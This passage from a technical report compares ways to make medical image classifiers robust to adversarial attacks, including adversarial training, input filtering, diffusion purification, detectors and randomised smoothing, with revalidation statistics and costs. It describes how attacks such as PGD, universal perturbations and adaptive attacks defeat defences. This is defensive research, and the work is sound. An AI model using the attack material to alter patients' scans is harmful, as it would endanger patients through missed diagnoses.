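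| Stomach cancer, AUROC (Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues) | 191 patients | 0.38/255 | 0.782 → 0.754 | 0.000 → 0.595 |

The eye-disease result is imprecise because it rests on only 240 test photographs. The ordinary model got about 171 of them right and the adversarially trained model about 141. If the two accuracies had come from separate samples, a 95% confidence interval for the loss would run from about 4 to 21 percentage points.

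The robust accuracy of 43.3% is below the roughly 50% that random guessing would score on a two-class task. Attacks could not change the predictions of a model that gave every image the same label, but that model would be useless for diagnosis. MART, another adversarial training method in the benchmark, had the best robust accuracy on this task at 49.2%, but its clean accuracy was only 55.0%. HAT had a higher clean accuracy of 62.5%, but its robust accuracy was only 21.3%. A manufacturer that compares methods on robust accuracy alone could choose a model that has learned very little.

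Dong and colleagues think the chest X-ray classifier improved because X-rays are so similar that small perturbations add useful variety to the training data. Training with larger perturbations, of up to 8/255, helped less, giving an AUROC of 0.714 on unaltered images. The ordinary model was weak, so the result may not apply to a good commercial product. Models that outline organs or lesions lost little accuracy. For lungs on X-rays, the Dice score, which measures overlap with the correct outline on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.988 to 0.981.

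For kidney cancer, the 0.006 drop in AUROC was smaller than the standard deviation across repeated training runs, which was 0.009. The stomach cancer model was trained on about a fifth as many patients and lost nearly five times as much. It also started from a much lower AUROC, so the smaller number of patients may not fully explain the larger loss.

### Separate settings for clean and attacked images

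Han and colleagues tested whether more data reduces the loss of accuracy. Plain adversarial training clearly reduced AUROC on their smaller datasets of knee MRI and lung CT scans, and reduced it less on 191,027 chest X-rays. They removed most of the remaining gap with dual batch normalisation.

Batch normalisation is a common layer that rescales the values passing through a network to a standard average and spread. Attacked images produce different averages and spreads from clean ones, so a layer that handles both uses statistics that fit neither exactly. Dual batch normalisation gives the network two sets of these layers, one for clean images and one for attacked images, and shares all other weights. Han and colleagues found no significant difference between adversarially trained models with this change and ordinarily trained models in AUROC, sensitivity or specificity (the share of healthy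 patients the model correctly clears).

The researchers repeated the training with 1% and 10% of the X-rays. For an enlarged heart, fluid in the lungs and pneumothorax, plain adversarial training did about as well with 10% of the data as with all of it, while the dual model kept improving as data was added. Pneumonia was an exception, because the adversarially trained models were less accurate and less stable than the ordinary one. Only 2.4% of the dataset's images show pneumonia, so even a large collection may contain too few examples of a particular disease. On 22,433 X-rays from another source, the dual model matched the ordinary one overall but was slightly worse on three conditions, including an enlarged heart.

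With dual batch normalisation, the software has to choose one set of layers before it knows whether anyone has altered the image. Han and colleagues found that switching sets greatly changed how smoothly the loss varied with the input, even though the other weights stayed the same. A manufacturer should measure both clean and robust accuracy with the set it will install, because high clean accuracy with one set and high robust accuracy with the other don't mean that one model has both. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues found that, on kidney cancer, dual batch normalisation made the network no more robust than plain adversarial training did.

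### Why the results differ

The perturbation budget probably explains much of the difference. The budget for the eye-disease model was about 21 times that for the tumour models, and a larger budget leaves fewer features the model can use. Mouton and colleagues also found that clean accuracy fell slightly further when they doubled their budget to 8/255.

Data size helps explain the results of Han and colleagues, but it can't be the only cause. In the experiments by Mouton and colleagues, models lost at least ten points on each of two of the larger datasets. The images in those datasets were tiny, and shrinking an image may remove the visible signs that a robust model depends on. The task also matters. A lung outline is a large shape that survives small changes to pixels, while early diabetic eye disease may appear as a few small dots.

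Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used the same training method on three kinds of image. Adversarial training did not reduce accuracy on unaltered images in a set of 6,432 chest X-rays, but it did in a set of 3,119 ultrasound frames. On high-resolution mammograms, plain adversarial training made the model only about five points more robust than ordinary training did for most attack strengths. They tuned the learning settings for the ordinary model and reused them for the others, which may have put adversarial training at a disadvantage.

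Developers have some control over the balance between clean and robust accuracy. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) trained networks on CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday photographs, using a mixture of perturbation budgets and varying the share of clean images. Increasing that share raised a ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 92.08% to 92.77% and its robust accuracy at 8/255 from 43.45% to 44.85%. In a larger network, clean accuracy also rose, but robust accuracy fell from 48.27% to 46.63%. No one seems to have shown that this mixture works as well on medical images.

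### Attacks outside the training recipe

Adversarial training usually also protects against attacks calculated in other ways, as long as they stay within the budget used in training. In the kidney cancer experiments, Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues trained a ResNet on PGD attacks, and AutoAttack's success rate at the same budget fell from 48.67% to 6.89%. The success rate of a black-box attack that needs no gradients fell from 24.00% to 2.00%.

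The protection disappeared when they increased the budget to 0.1, about 67 times the training budget. PGD then succeeded against 72.44% of images with the adversarially trained ResNet, compared with 64.00% with the ordinary one. They consider attacks this strong less of a practical concern because people begin to notice the changes at around that level. Another attack, AdvDrop, removes fine detail from an image instead of adding noise. At its strongest setting, it succeeded against 55.78% of images with the ordinary ResNet and 75.78% with the adversarially trained one. A manufacturer that tests only with added noise would miss this weakness.

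An attacker can also use a universal perturbation, a single pattern calculated once and added to every image. This suits someone who has taken control of a scanner or image archive and wants to alter scans as they pass through. Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto (2021), in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification*, retrained an Inception V3 network against such patterns. They generated ten patterns, added them to half the training images, trained for five more epochs and repeated the process five times. The fooling rate is the share of images whose predicted label changes when the attacker adds a newly calculated pattern.

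| Images | Training images | Fooling rate before | Fooling rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retinal OCT scans, four classes | 7,840 | 70.2% | 13.1% |
| Chest X-rays, two classes | 1,800 | 81.7% | 46.7% |
| Skin lesions, seven classes | 7,000 | 92.2% | 82.1% |

The chest X-ray result is much worse than the drop in fooling rate from 81.7% to 46.7% suggests, because the retrained model would still miss most of the pneumonia under attack. Hirano and colleagues found that it called most attacked X-rays normal. Half of the test images showed pneumonia, so a model that calls every attacked X-ray normal has a fooling rate of only about 50%. Even on the retinal scans, the retrained model misread about 40% of the normal images under attack.

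This retraining didn't reduce accuracy on unaltered images, possibly because training on ten fixed patterns constrains a network much less than training on a new worst-case attack for every image. It worked better against attacks aimed at one chosen diagnosis. On retinal scans and chest X-rays, their success rate fell from about 95% to the rate at which the network would give that diagnosis without an attack.

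Protection may also weaken on images from other hospitals. Dong and colleagues adversarially trained CLIP, a model that links images with text, on one X-ray collection and tested it on three others. On PadChest, which covers 192 diseases, the best version's AUROC under attack was 0.505, almost the same as guessing, though they conclude that the model's robustness carried over well. Their comparison includes no version without adversarial training, so we can't tell from it how much the training helped.

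### Would a different network avoid the trade-off?

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another, while a convolutional network such as ResNet builds up from small local patterns. Ghaffari Laleh and colleagues compared the two on kidney cancer, without adversarially training either. On unaltered images, the transformer had an AUROC of 0.958 and the ResNet 0.960. Under a PGD attack at 0.38/255, the transformer's AUROC fell to 0.827 and the ResNet's to 0.429.

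The transformer might have been more robust only because it was larger and had been pretrained on more images, so the researchers also tested BiT, a convolutional network that was larger than the ResNet and had more pretraining. Most attacks that added noise fooled BiT at least as often as they fooled the ResNet. The transformer's loss was less sensitive to pixel changes, possibly because its patches capture less fine detail. The abstract overstates the results by calling transformers "orders of magnitude more robust". Within the small budgets, noise attacks succeeded about 3.5 to 10 times less often against the transformer than against the ResNet.

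Adversarial training still gave better protection than changing the network. The adversarially trained ResNet had an AUROC of 0.932 under the same attack and lost 0.006 on unaltered images. Adversarial training lowered the transformer's AUROC by 0.020 on unaltered images and brought it to 0.906 under attack. An ordinary transformer is a reasonable choice for a manufacturer starting a new product, since training it doesn't require generating attacks. For a product already on sale, replacing the network means building a new model, which needs at least as much testing as a retrained one.

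### Proving that sensitivity has not fallen

Han and colleagues report no significant difference, but this doesn't show that the models are equally good. A small study can easily miss a real loss in accuracy. For example, the COVID-19 classifier in *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* (Hirano, Koga and Takemoto, 2020) had only 31 COVID-19 X-rays in its test set, so missing one more would lower its measured sensitivity by more than three percentage points.

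A manufacturer can use a non-inferiority test instead. It decides beforehand on the largest loss it would accept, called the margin, and then has to collect enough evidence to rule out a loss that large. The test is cheaper if both versions of the model read the same X-rays, because patients on whom the two versions agree contribute nothing to the difference. Only the discordant cases matter, where one version detects the disease and the other misses it. The number of diseased patients needed is approximately

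$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha}+z_{\beta})^2\,(p - d^2)}{(\Delta - d)^2}$$

Here Δ is the margin, d is the true loss of sensitivity and p is the share of discordant cases among diseased patients. The two z values set how often the test may err. The following assumptions are illustrative and don't come from a regulator or a real product:

- The margin is two percentage points, so the manufacturer accepts up to two more missed diagnoses for every 100 patients with the disease.
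- The two versions disagree on 6% of diseased patients.
- If the true loss equals the margin, the retrained model has a 2.5% chance of passing (a one-sided alpha of 0.025).
- If the true loss is d, the retrained model has an 80% chance of passing (80% power).

The last two assumptions give z values of 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85. If retraining doesn't lower sensitivity, the manufacturer needs 7.85 × 0.06 / 0.02², or about 1,180 diseased patients. If retraining lowers sensitivity by one point, only one point of the margin remains, and the number rises to 7.85 × 0.0599 / 0.01², or about 4,700.

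| True loss of sensitivity | Patients needed, 6% discordant | Patients needed, 12% discordant |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,180 | 2,350 |
| 0.5 points | 2,090 | 4,190 |
| 1 point | 4,700 | 9,410 |
| 1.5 points | 18,770 | 37,600 |

With 1,180 patients, the two models would give different results for about 71. The confidence interval extends about 1.4 points either side of the measured loss, so the retrained model passes if that loss is below about 0.6 points. This means it can miss at most about seven more patients in total than the old model.

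A discordance of 6% may be too low an estimate. The hypothetical product misses 10% of diseased patients, so 6% discordance means that seven of every ten patients missed by one version are also missed by the other. If the two versions made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on 18%, and the test would need about 3,530 diseased patients even if retraining caused no loss of accuracy. Adversarial training changes which features a model uses, so the true discordance could be well above 6%. A pilot test on a few hundred diseased patients would let the manufacturer estimate it before paying for the full test.

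Finding enough patients with the disease is a large part of the work. If 5% of people who have a chest X-ray have the disease, finding 1,180 cases requires about 23,600 consecutive X-rays, and finding 4,700 requires 94,000. The manufacturer can instead search hospital archives for diagnosed patients, but it must avoid selecting only the obvious cases, which both versions of the AI would detect.

If a manufacturer collects 1,180 diseased and 1,180 healthy X-rays and pays three radiologists an assumed $5 each to read every image, the labels cost about $35,000. With 4,700 of each, they cost $141,000. Testing would therefore cost roughly five to 20 times as much as the computation for the full programme of 25 adversarial training runs, which cost $6,750. A manufacturer that already had a large, unused collection of labelled images would pay much less for testing.

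### Losses in particular groups of patients

A small average loss in sensitivity can hide a much larger loss in one group. If overall sensitivity falls by one point and the whole loss occurs in a group that makes up 10% of diseased patients, sensitivity in that group falls by ten points. *CheXclusion* (2020), which examined ordinary chest X-ray classifiers by race, age and insurance type, similarly notes that sick members of a group can go without a correct diagnosis even when overall accuracy is high.

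Adversarial training could widen such gaps. The pneumonia result from Han and colleagues suggests that it works poorly when examples are scarce, as they are for small groups of patients. Published results by sex, age or race are hard to find for adversarially trained diagnostic models, so the risk is plausible but its size is unknown.

*Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (2026) describes a method a manufacturer could use, which resamples the test images so that the groups are equally represented and the disease is equally common in each. A difference in AUROC between groups then reflects the model's behaviour rather than disease prevalence. But resampling doesn't add new patients, so to apply the two-point test separately to each of four groups, the manufacturer would still need about 1,180 diseased patients per group, or 4,720 in all,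 even if retraining didn't reduce accuracy.

### The rest of revalidation

Before any of these tests, the manufacturer has to reset the decision threshold, the score above which the product reports disease. A retrained network can rank patients almost as well as the old one but give them quite different scores, so with the old threshold it might miss many more patients or raise many more false alarms. AUROC doesn't depend on a threshold, so the small AUROC losses in the tumour studies don't show what would happen in a clinic.

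Resetting the threshold can restore 90% sensitivity, but at the expense of more false alarms. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 950 are healthy, the product would wrongly flag about 143 instead of 95 if specificity fell from 90% to 85%. The manufacturer therefore has to test specificity as well, with its own margin.

Setting the threshold also takes a lot of data. If the manufacturer chooses it using 300 diseased patients, the true sensitivity could easily be 3.4 points above or below the intended 90%, which is more than the whole margin. Reducing this to one point takes about 3,460 diseased patients. The patients used to set the threshold must not be in the final test, because a threshold chosen to suit the test images would make the product look better than it is.

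If the product shows doctors a probability, the manufacturer should also check calibration, meaning whether about 80% of patients with a score of 80% have the disease. Martínez-Martínez and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, which reflects both calibration and accuracy. It got worse for several of their models when the contrast changed.

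The final test also needs images that played no part in development. The tuning programme compares 20 combinations of budget and learning rate. If all 20 models were equally good, any two disagreed on 6% of patients, and the manufacturer picked the one that did best on 1,180 diseased patients, that model's sensitivity would look about 0.9 points higher than it is. Luck would then account for almost half the margin. Each new version needs a test on unused images, so a manufacturer that retrains every year needs a regular supply of new cases.

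Images from the same patient must all go in either the training set or the test set. The ultrasound dataset of Martínez-Martínez and colleagues, for example, has 3,119 frames from only 195 videos. If frames from one video appear in both sets, the test partly measures how well the model has memorized that patient. Some of the new images should come from hospitals that supplied no training data, because the slight losses Han and colleagues found for an enlarged heart appeared only on the outside dataset.

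The manufacturer tests robustness separately, using AutoAttack and attacks that were not part of training. Full recovery is not a realistic standard for these tests, because *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*, a review, concludes that adversarial training rarely restores a model's original performance under attack. Even the kidney cancer model, which came closest among the examples here, had an AUROC of 0.932 under attack, compared with 0.960 originally.

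A reader study may be necessary too, because most diagnostic software advises a doctor who makes the final decision. Radiologists read the same cases with the old and new versions of the software, usually several weeks apart so that they don't remember the cases, and the manufacturer compares their diagnoses. Ten radiologists reading 300 X-rays twice would produce 6,000 readings, which would cost $30,000 at the assumed price. The study can reveal effects that testing the software alone can't, such as doctors dismissing a correct warning because the new version gives more false alarms.

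Han and colleagues asked six radiologists to rate, from 0 to 5, how well saliency maps pointed to the disease. These maps highlight the pixels that most affect a model's answer. On X-rays, the average rating was 0.57 for the ordinary model, 2.20 with plain adversarial training and 2.69 with dual batch normalisation. Better maps could help doctors judge when to trust the software, but the study didn't test whether the radiologists made better diagnoses with them. A manufacturer that wants to claim that benefit would have to prove it with a reader study.

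## Can filtering the input protect a model without retraining it?

Filtering the input can greatly reduce the harm from attacks that weren't designed to get past the filter, without changing the model's weights. It has done much worse against attackers who know about it. When researchers retested five published defences for medical images with attacks designed for each one, all five failed. Filtering also moves computation from training to patient care, since the hospital has to filter every image it reads.

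An input-processing defence filters, reconstructs or screens an image before it reaches the unchanged model. Simple versions don't need the model's weights or training images, so a hospital could in principle place one between its image archive and an AI product it has bought.

### Compression and smoothing

Adversarial perturbations are usually tiny changes that vary from pixel to pixel, and compression and smoothing remove such fine detail. JPEG compression splits an image into small blocks, describes each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and records the fine patterns less precisely. A median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the pixels around it, and either method takes a few milliseconds.

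These filters can't distinguish a perturbation from a small sign of disease. Suppose a chest X-ray covers 43 cm of the body and the hypothetical product shrinks it to 224 pixels across, so each pixel covers about 1.9 mm. A bright spot 4 mm wide then fills a two-by-two square of pixels. A three-by-three median filter replaces each pixel with the middle value of the nine pixels centred on it. At most four of the nine are bright, so the middle value is always dark and the spot disappears. Dong and colleagues note that the regions that matter for diagnosis often occupy only a few pixels, and *HQMSGAN*, a paper on image defences, also warns that smoothing may remove vital details.

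*MedRDF* (Xu, Zhang and Zhang, 2021) tested a median filter on a ResNet-18 that classified chest X-rays as COVID-19, viral pneumonia or normal. Clean accuracy stayed at 94.4%, and accuracy under a single-step attack at 8/255 rose from 5.6% to 35.2%. Under a 20-step PGD attack, accuracy was zero with or without the filter. Randomly resizing and padding each X-ray cut clean accuracy to 66.2%.

### Learned denoisers

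A learned denoiser is a neural network that cleans an image before the diagnostic model reads it. According to Dong and colleagues, it is usually trained to keep the diagnostic model's error low on both attacked and unaltered images after cleaning. The developer adjusts only the denoiser and leaves the diagnostic model unchanged. The denoiser can learn to keep details that a median filter would erase.

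Training a denoiser uses up some of the time saved by not retraining the model, especially if the developer has to generate attacks for the denoiser to learn from. Xu and colleagues tested ComDefend, a pair of networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. With a ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, ComDefend took 2.53 hours to train, compared with 4.17 for adversarial training. On small images of skin lesions, the times were 5.01 and 6.03 hours. ComDefend also cut the ResNet-50's clean accuracy on chest X-rays from 92.6% to 82.3%, a loss of 10.3 points, compared with 1.8 for adversarial training.

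A more recent design, AdvPurify-GAN, comes from *purifying medical images with generative adversarial networks* (2026). A generative adversarial network trains a generator to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. The paper reports that AdvPurify-GAN compares favourably with existing defences under standard attacks. But a realistic image can still differ from the original in ways that matter clinically, so a manufacturer would have to check that the generator doesn't remove or invent small lesions.

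### Diffusion purification

A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images in small steps. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which uses such a model as a filter. DiffPure first adds enough random noise to mask the attacker's perturbation. The diffusion model then reconstructs a clean image, and the diagnostic model analyzes it.

The developer has to choose how much noise to add. *NADD* (Nguyen, Ta and colleagues, 2026) explains that attacked and clean images become more alike as noise increases, so less of the attack survives. However, the noise also hides the original content, and the reconstruction may belong to a different class. On a chest X-ray, the noise could hide a small nodule, and a diffusion model trained mainly on healthy chests might replace it with normal lung.

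Papers from 2025 treat this loss of detail as a central weakness. *Divide and Conquer* (Pei, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) argues that adding the same noise everywhere damages normal pixels and causes wrong predictions, so it varies the noise across the image. *Diffusion-based Adversarial Purification from the Perspective of the Frequency Domain* (2025) concludes that earlier methods disrupt image content too much. *DBLP* (2025) identifies loss of detail and slow processing as the two main limitations.

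Processing has become faster. Nguyen and colleagues timed several methods on 256-by-256-pixel images, using an Nvidia H100, a data-centre GPU. DiffPure took 4.13 seconds per image, a more elaborate successor took 46.98, and their own method, NADD, took 1.08. On ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, NADD's robust accuracy was 44.23% under AutoAttack at 4/255. They report this as a record for both purification and adversarial training, though the classifier was still wrong on more than half of the attacked images.

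Because the noise is random, the same X-ray can produce a different reconstruction each time. *Keep It Real* (2025) shows three visibly different outputs from one photograph, and reports that the classifier could later misread an image it had read correctly before. A hospital would struggle to investigate a missed diagnosis if the software gave a different result when staff reran it on the same scan. The manufacturer could make the result repeatable by storing the random numbers used for each patient.

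### Detectors that reject suspicious images

A detector leaves the image unchanged and determines whether to pass it to the model. Some detectors look for unusual activity inside the diagnostic network. Others reconstruct the image and flag it if the reconstruction error is large. *Auto encoder-based defense mechanism against popular adversarial attacks in deep learning* describes another approach for chest X-rays and health records, which looks for anomalies in the explanations of a model's decisions and doesn't need retraining for each new attack.

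A detector can also limit the damage from purification by sending only suspicious images to the purifier. *MedFedPure* (Karami, Nemati and colleagues, 2025) did this for brain MRI scans. Images with a high reconstruction error go to a diffusion model, which cleans them more heavily when the detector is more confident that something is wrong. Accuracy under strong attacks rose from 49.50% to 87.33%, and accuracy on clean images was 97.67%. However, the paper's attack uses the classifier's gradients and leaves out the detector and the purifier. The system also uses a specially trained group of three networks for each hospital, so a product with fixed weights might not gain as much.

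Some screening methods need access to the model's internals. *Secure yet fragile*, a study of medical models that link images with text, uses one that checks whether the model's internal description of an image stays unusually stable under random noise. If it does, the method calculates a counter-perturbation from the model's gradients. A hospital couldn't do this with a sealed commercial product.

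False alarms are a serious problem because attacks are probably rare. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 5% of unaltered images, and attackers alter one X-ray in every 100,000. Staff would have to examine about 5,000 false alarms to find the one attack, if the detector caught it. A hospital that reads 300 chest X-rays a day would get about 15 false alarms daily. A detector that looks for anything unusual could also wrongly flag patients with rare anatomy or metal implants more often than other patients.

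### MedRDF: noise, a filter and a vote

Xu and colleagues designed MedRDF for medical models already in use, and call it "retrain-less". For each image, the program does the following:

1. It makes 10,000 copies and adds different random noise to each.
2. It runs a simple filter over every copy to remove most of the noise.
3. The unchanged diagnostic model reads all the copies, and the program counts the diagnoses.
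4. The most common diagnosis wins, unless the top two are too close to separate, in which case the program gives no answer.

Xu and colleagues reason that adversarial examples lie in small pockets where the model is wrong, surrounded by images it classifies correctly. Adding random noise to copies of an adversarial image moves most of them out of the pocket, so a majority vote gives the correct label.

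MedRDF needs the filter because the diagnostic model was never trained to classify noisy images. With Gaussian noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, its clean accuracy was 28.8% without a filter and 94.2% with a median filter. Salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, gave the best protection when followed by a median filter. The next table compares that version with other defences for the ResNet-18 on chest X-rays, at a budget of 8/255.

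| Defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 100-step PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4% | 0.0% | 0.51 hours |
| ComDefend | 88.3% | 63.2% | 1.30 hours |
| Adversarial training | 95.2% | 65.0% | 1.50 hours |
| TRADES | 87.6% | 71.4% | 1.97 hours |
| MedRDF | 91.2% | 89.6% | 0.51 hours |

The 95.6% clean accuracy in the paper's own comparison is for a version of MedRDF with a different filter, which reached only 54.0% under the same attack. The version in the table loses 3.2 points of clean accuracy. A 3.2-point loss in sensitivity would fail the two-point test for the hypothetical product. With a ResNet-50, the loss in clean accuracy was only one point.

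**The confidence score.** MedRDF also reports a Robust Metric, which measures how clearly the winning diagnosis beat the runner-up:

$$\mathrm{RM} = \frac{K\,(n_A - n_B)}{n}$$

Here K is the number of possible diagnoses, n the number of copies, and n_A and n_B the votes for the top two diagnoses. If 7,000 of 10,000 copies vote for COVID-19, 2,000 for viral pneumonia and 1,000 for normal, the score is 3 × (7,000 − 2,000) / 10,000, or 1.5. Xu and colleagues suggest that a doctor review any case that scores below 1. With three possible diagnoses, a score of 1 means the top diagnosis has at least five-ninths of the votes.

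The rule for giving no answer is much less strict. It applies only when the winner's lead could be chance, tested at a significance level of 0.001. When 10,000 votes divide between two diagnoses, a lead of about 330 is enough for an answer. A patient can therefore get a diagnosis from a vote of 5,200 to 4,800, and the doctor's only warning would be the low score.

With the ResNet-50, the score fell below 1 for 7.8% of unaltered X-rays. These included about 84% of the system's mistakes, so the score seems useful even without an attack. At 300 X-rays a day, a doctor would have to re-examine about 23. With another network, 13.4% of X-rays scored below 1.

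The attack results probably overstate MedRDF's robustness. In several experiments, MedRDF was more accurate on attacked images than on clean ones. On skin lesions with a ResNet-50, its accuracy was 68.7% on clean images and 78.5% under a seven-step PGD attack. An attack aimed at the whole system could never raise its accuracy, because the attacker could always leave the image alone. The attacked images were probably made to fool the diagnostic network by itself, without the noise, the filter and the vote. Adversarially trained models are normally tested with attacks calculated against those same models, so the table doesn't show that MedRDF is more robust than they are.

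### What randomised smoothing can guarantee

MedRDF borrows its vote from randomised smoothing, a method that can prove that no small perturbation changes the result. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, give the exact guarantee for Gaussian noise. The smoothed classifier returns whichever class the ordinary model most often gives to noisy copies of the image. With two classes, its answer can't change as long as the perturbation is shorter than

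$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

R is the certified radius, σ is the standard deviation of the noise, and p is the probability that the model assigns the winning class to a noisy copy. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The length of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to the pixel values.

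The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the image, and an attacker who alters the image moves the cloud. If 90% of the original cloud lies on the correct side of the model's decision boundary, the worst possible boundary is flat, at right angles to the attacker's move, and 1.28 standard deviations from the centre, because 90% of a normal distribution falls below that point. The attacker has to move the cloud that far before half of the copies cross the boundary and the vote changes. For more than two classes, the radius is σ/2 times the difference between Φ⁻¹ of the winner's share of the vote and Φ⁻¹ of the runner-up's share.

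With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.90, the certified radius is 0.25 × 1.28, or 0.32. The hypothetical product's image has 150,528 values. Changing each by 1/255 gives a perturbation of length √150,528 / 255, or 1.52, which is nearly five times the radius. The guarantee covers a change of 1/255 to only about 6,700 values, or a change of about 0.2/255 to all of them. In the pneumothorax experiment by Ma and colleagues, an attack of 0.3/255 was enough to reduce accuracy to 0.56%.

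Certifying a larger radius requires more noise or more agreement among the copies. Cohen and colleagues show that even if 100,000 copies all agree, the program can certify a radius of only about 4σ, or 1.0 in this example. Doubling σ to 0.5 would make 1.52 reachable if about 99.9% of copies agreed, but on ImageNet, the same doubling lowered accuracy on unaltered photographs from 67% to 57%. Cohen and colleagues expect high-resolution images to tolerate more noise, which seems reasonable for an enlarged heart but less so for a lesion of a few pixels.

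The guarantee holds however the developer trained the model, but getting a useful radius depends on the training. A model that has never seen noisy images will misread most of the copies, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs on noise. Doing the same for an existing product would mean retraining it. MedRDF avoids this by filtering each copy. The theorem would cover its Gaussian version, because the filter and the network together count as one classifier, but Xu and colleagues report no certified radius. At their noise level of 0.1, the certified radius would be at most 0.32 even if 10,000 copies all received the same label, while their 8/255 attacks can have a length of 12.2. The theorem doesn't directly cover the salt-and-pepper version, which gave the best results.

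### Attackers who know about the defence

In *The Security of Deep Learning Defences for Medical Imaging*, Levy, Amit and colleagues (2022) rebuilt five published defences and confirmed that each worked roughly as its designers had reported. They then tested each one with an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. Two of the defences changed the diagnostic model itself, one by combining several networks and the other by adding layers, and neither withstood the attack. The other three used detection or denoising.

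| Defence | Unaltered images | Attack from the original paper | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector, chest X-rays | 95.2% | 90.4% | 4% |
| Denoiser built into the model, chest X-rays | 85.5% | 43.2% | 3% |
| Detector with adversarial training, chest X-rays | 79.5% | 45.4% | 19.4% |
| Detector with adversarial training, retinal scans | 99% | 52.1% | 14.1% |

The same thing happens with simple filters outside medicine. *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) tested defences for AI systems that operate web pages from screenshots, using perturbations large enough to notice. With a JPEG filter, accuracy was 40.0% against an attacker who ignored the filter and 8.3% against one who allowed for it. With added random noise, the figures were 39.6% and 12.1%. The experiment covered only 60 pages, but the drops are too large to be chance. The paper adds that adaptive attacks have also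 lowered the robustness reported for diffusion purification.

One defense of input filtering is that its critics assume an attacker who knows too much. The designers of the denoiser that Levy and colleagues tested claimed only that it protected against attackers with limited knowledge. Levy and colleagues limited their attacker's knowledge in the same way and still brought accuracy down to 3%. They add that an attacker could buy a commercial product and extract its model.

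Some recent defences have also passed harder tests. Nguyen and colleagues measured their 44.23% with attacks that took the purifier into account. This is good evidence that purification can protect a model, although a stronger attack might still lower the figure. The result also comes from photographs, where losing a few pixels of detail matters less than it does on a mammogram.

Defenders can also argue that a slow, random defence is expensive to attack. *Keep It Real* reports a successful attack on a diffusion purifier that took two A100 GPUs two days, a rate of 16 images per GPU per day. That rate would discourage someone from altering every scan in a hospital, but not from targeting a single patient. The manufacturer faces the same cost when it tests the defence. Attacking 1,000 X-rays at this rate would take about 62 GPU-days, or $4,500 at the assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour.

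The strongest reply is a certified radius, within which no future attack can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker may still be able to make the vote so close that the program gives no answer. For most products, the radius is also too small to replace other protection. Levy and colleagues conclude that hospitals would do better to secure their networks and use digital signatures, which show whether anyone has altered an image.

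### The engineering bill

Running the diagnostic model thousands of times per patient can use more computation than retraining it. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds to certify one photograph with 100,000 runs of a ResNet-50, the same network as in the hypothetical product. At that rate, 10,000 runs take 11 seconds, so a hospital that reads 300 chest X-rays a day would need 55 minutes of GPU time daily. After about 98 days, it would have used the 90 GPU-hours of a TRADES run. If a vendor had 100 hospitals of this size, they would use the 2,250 GPU-hours of the entire tuning programme in 25 days.

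| Copies per X-ray | Time per X-ray | GPU-hours per hospital per year | Cost at $3 per GPU-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 s | 5 | $14 |
| 10,000 | 11 s | 335 | $1,000 |
| 100,000 | 110 s | 3,350 | $10,000 |

Fewer copies may be enough for an answer without a certificate. When Xu and colleagues tested the ResNet-18 on chest X-rays, using 100 copies instead of 10,000 lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point under each of three attacks, for example from 86.2% to 85.4% under the most damaging one. But with fewer copies, the vote is more often too close to give an answer. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' program gave no answer for 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. If a diagnostic product behaved the same way, using 100 copies would leave 36 of the hospital's 300 daily X-rays without a result.

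The GPU may be harder to provide than the money to run it. Diagnostic software may run on a modest server or a computer attached to a scanner, and neither may have a suitable GPU. Sending images to a data centre avoids buying a GPU for each site, but makes the product depend on a network connection. A hospital could run MedRDF around a sealed product using only its diagnoses, not its weights, but would need permission to submit 10,000 images per patient. That would be prohibitively expensive if the vendor charges for each analysis.

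Delay matters most in emergencies. Eleven seconds is acceptable for a routine X-ray, but if ten X-rays arrive together and share one GPU, the last patient waits almost two minutes. On a head CT of 100 slices, NADD would take about 1.8 minutes at the speed measured on photographs, while the slowest method that Nguyen and colleagues timed would take 78 minutes. A stroke team can't wait that long, so the hospital would need more GPUs or have to let urgent scans skip the filter. An attacker who could mark a scan as urgent would then avoid the defence.

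The hospital also has to decide what happens when the filter rejects an image or stops working. If the AI then reads the image unfiltered, the patient gets a prompt result without protection. If it refuses, a doctor has to read the scan without help, which may delay other patients. Doctors should always see the original scan because a purifier's output is partly invented, but the model's saliency map then refers to the purified image, which they haven't seen.

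Someone has to maintain the filter for as long as the product is in use. A new scanner, or a change to a scanner's noise-reduction software, could make a detector flag more ordinary images as suspicious until an engineer adjusted it. An update to the diagnostic model may also require new filter settings. Like any added program, the filter has its own security flaws and needs its own updates.

A filtered model still needs revalidation even though its weights are fixed, because the filter changes the model's input and therefore its output. The manufacturer has to retest sensitivity, specificity and the decision threshold, especially on small lesions. This may be cheaper than testing a retrained model. The two-point test would need about 390 diseased patients if a gentle filter changed the result for only 2% of them, compared with 1,180 when 6% of results change. A heavy filter or a purifier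 could change far more results. The American and European rules for modifications determine whether the filtered product also counts legally as a changed device.

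## Can a smaller update replace full retraining?

In tests on small photographs, updating about 5% of a network's parameters made it nearly as robust as full adversarial training did. A smaller update probably won't save much on revalidation, though, because the number of patients a manufacturer has to test depends on how many diagnoses change, and changing a few percent of the parameters can change many diagnoses.

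### A short adversarial fine-tune

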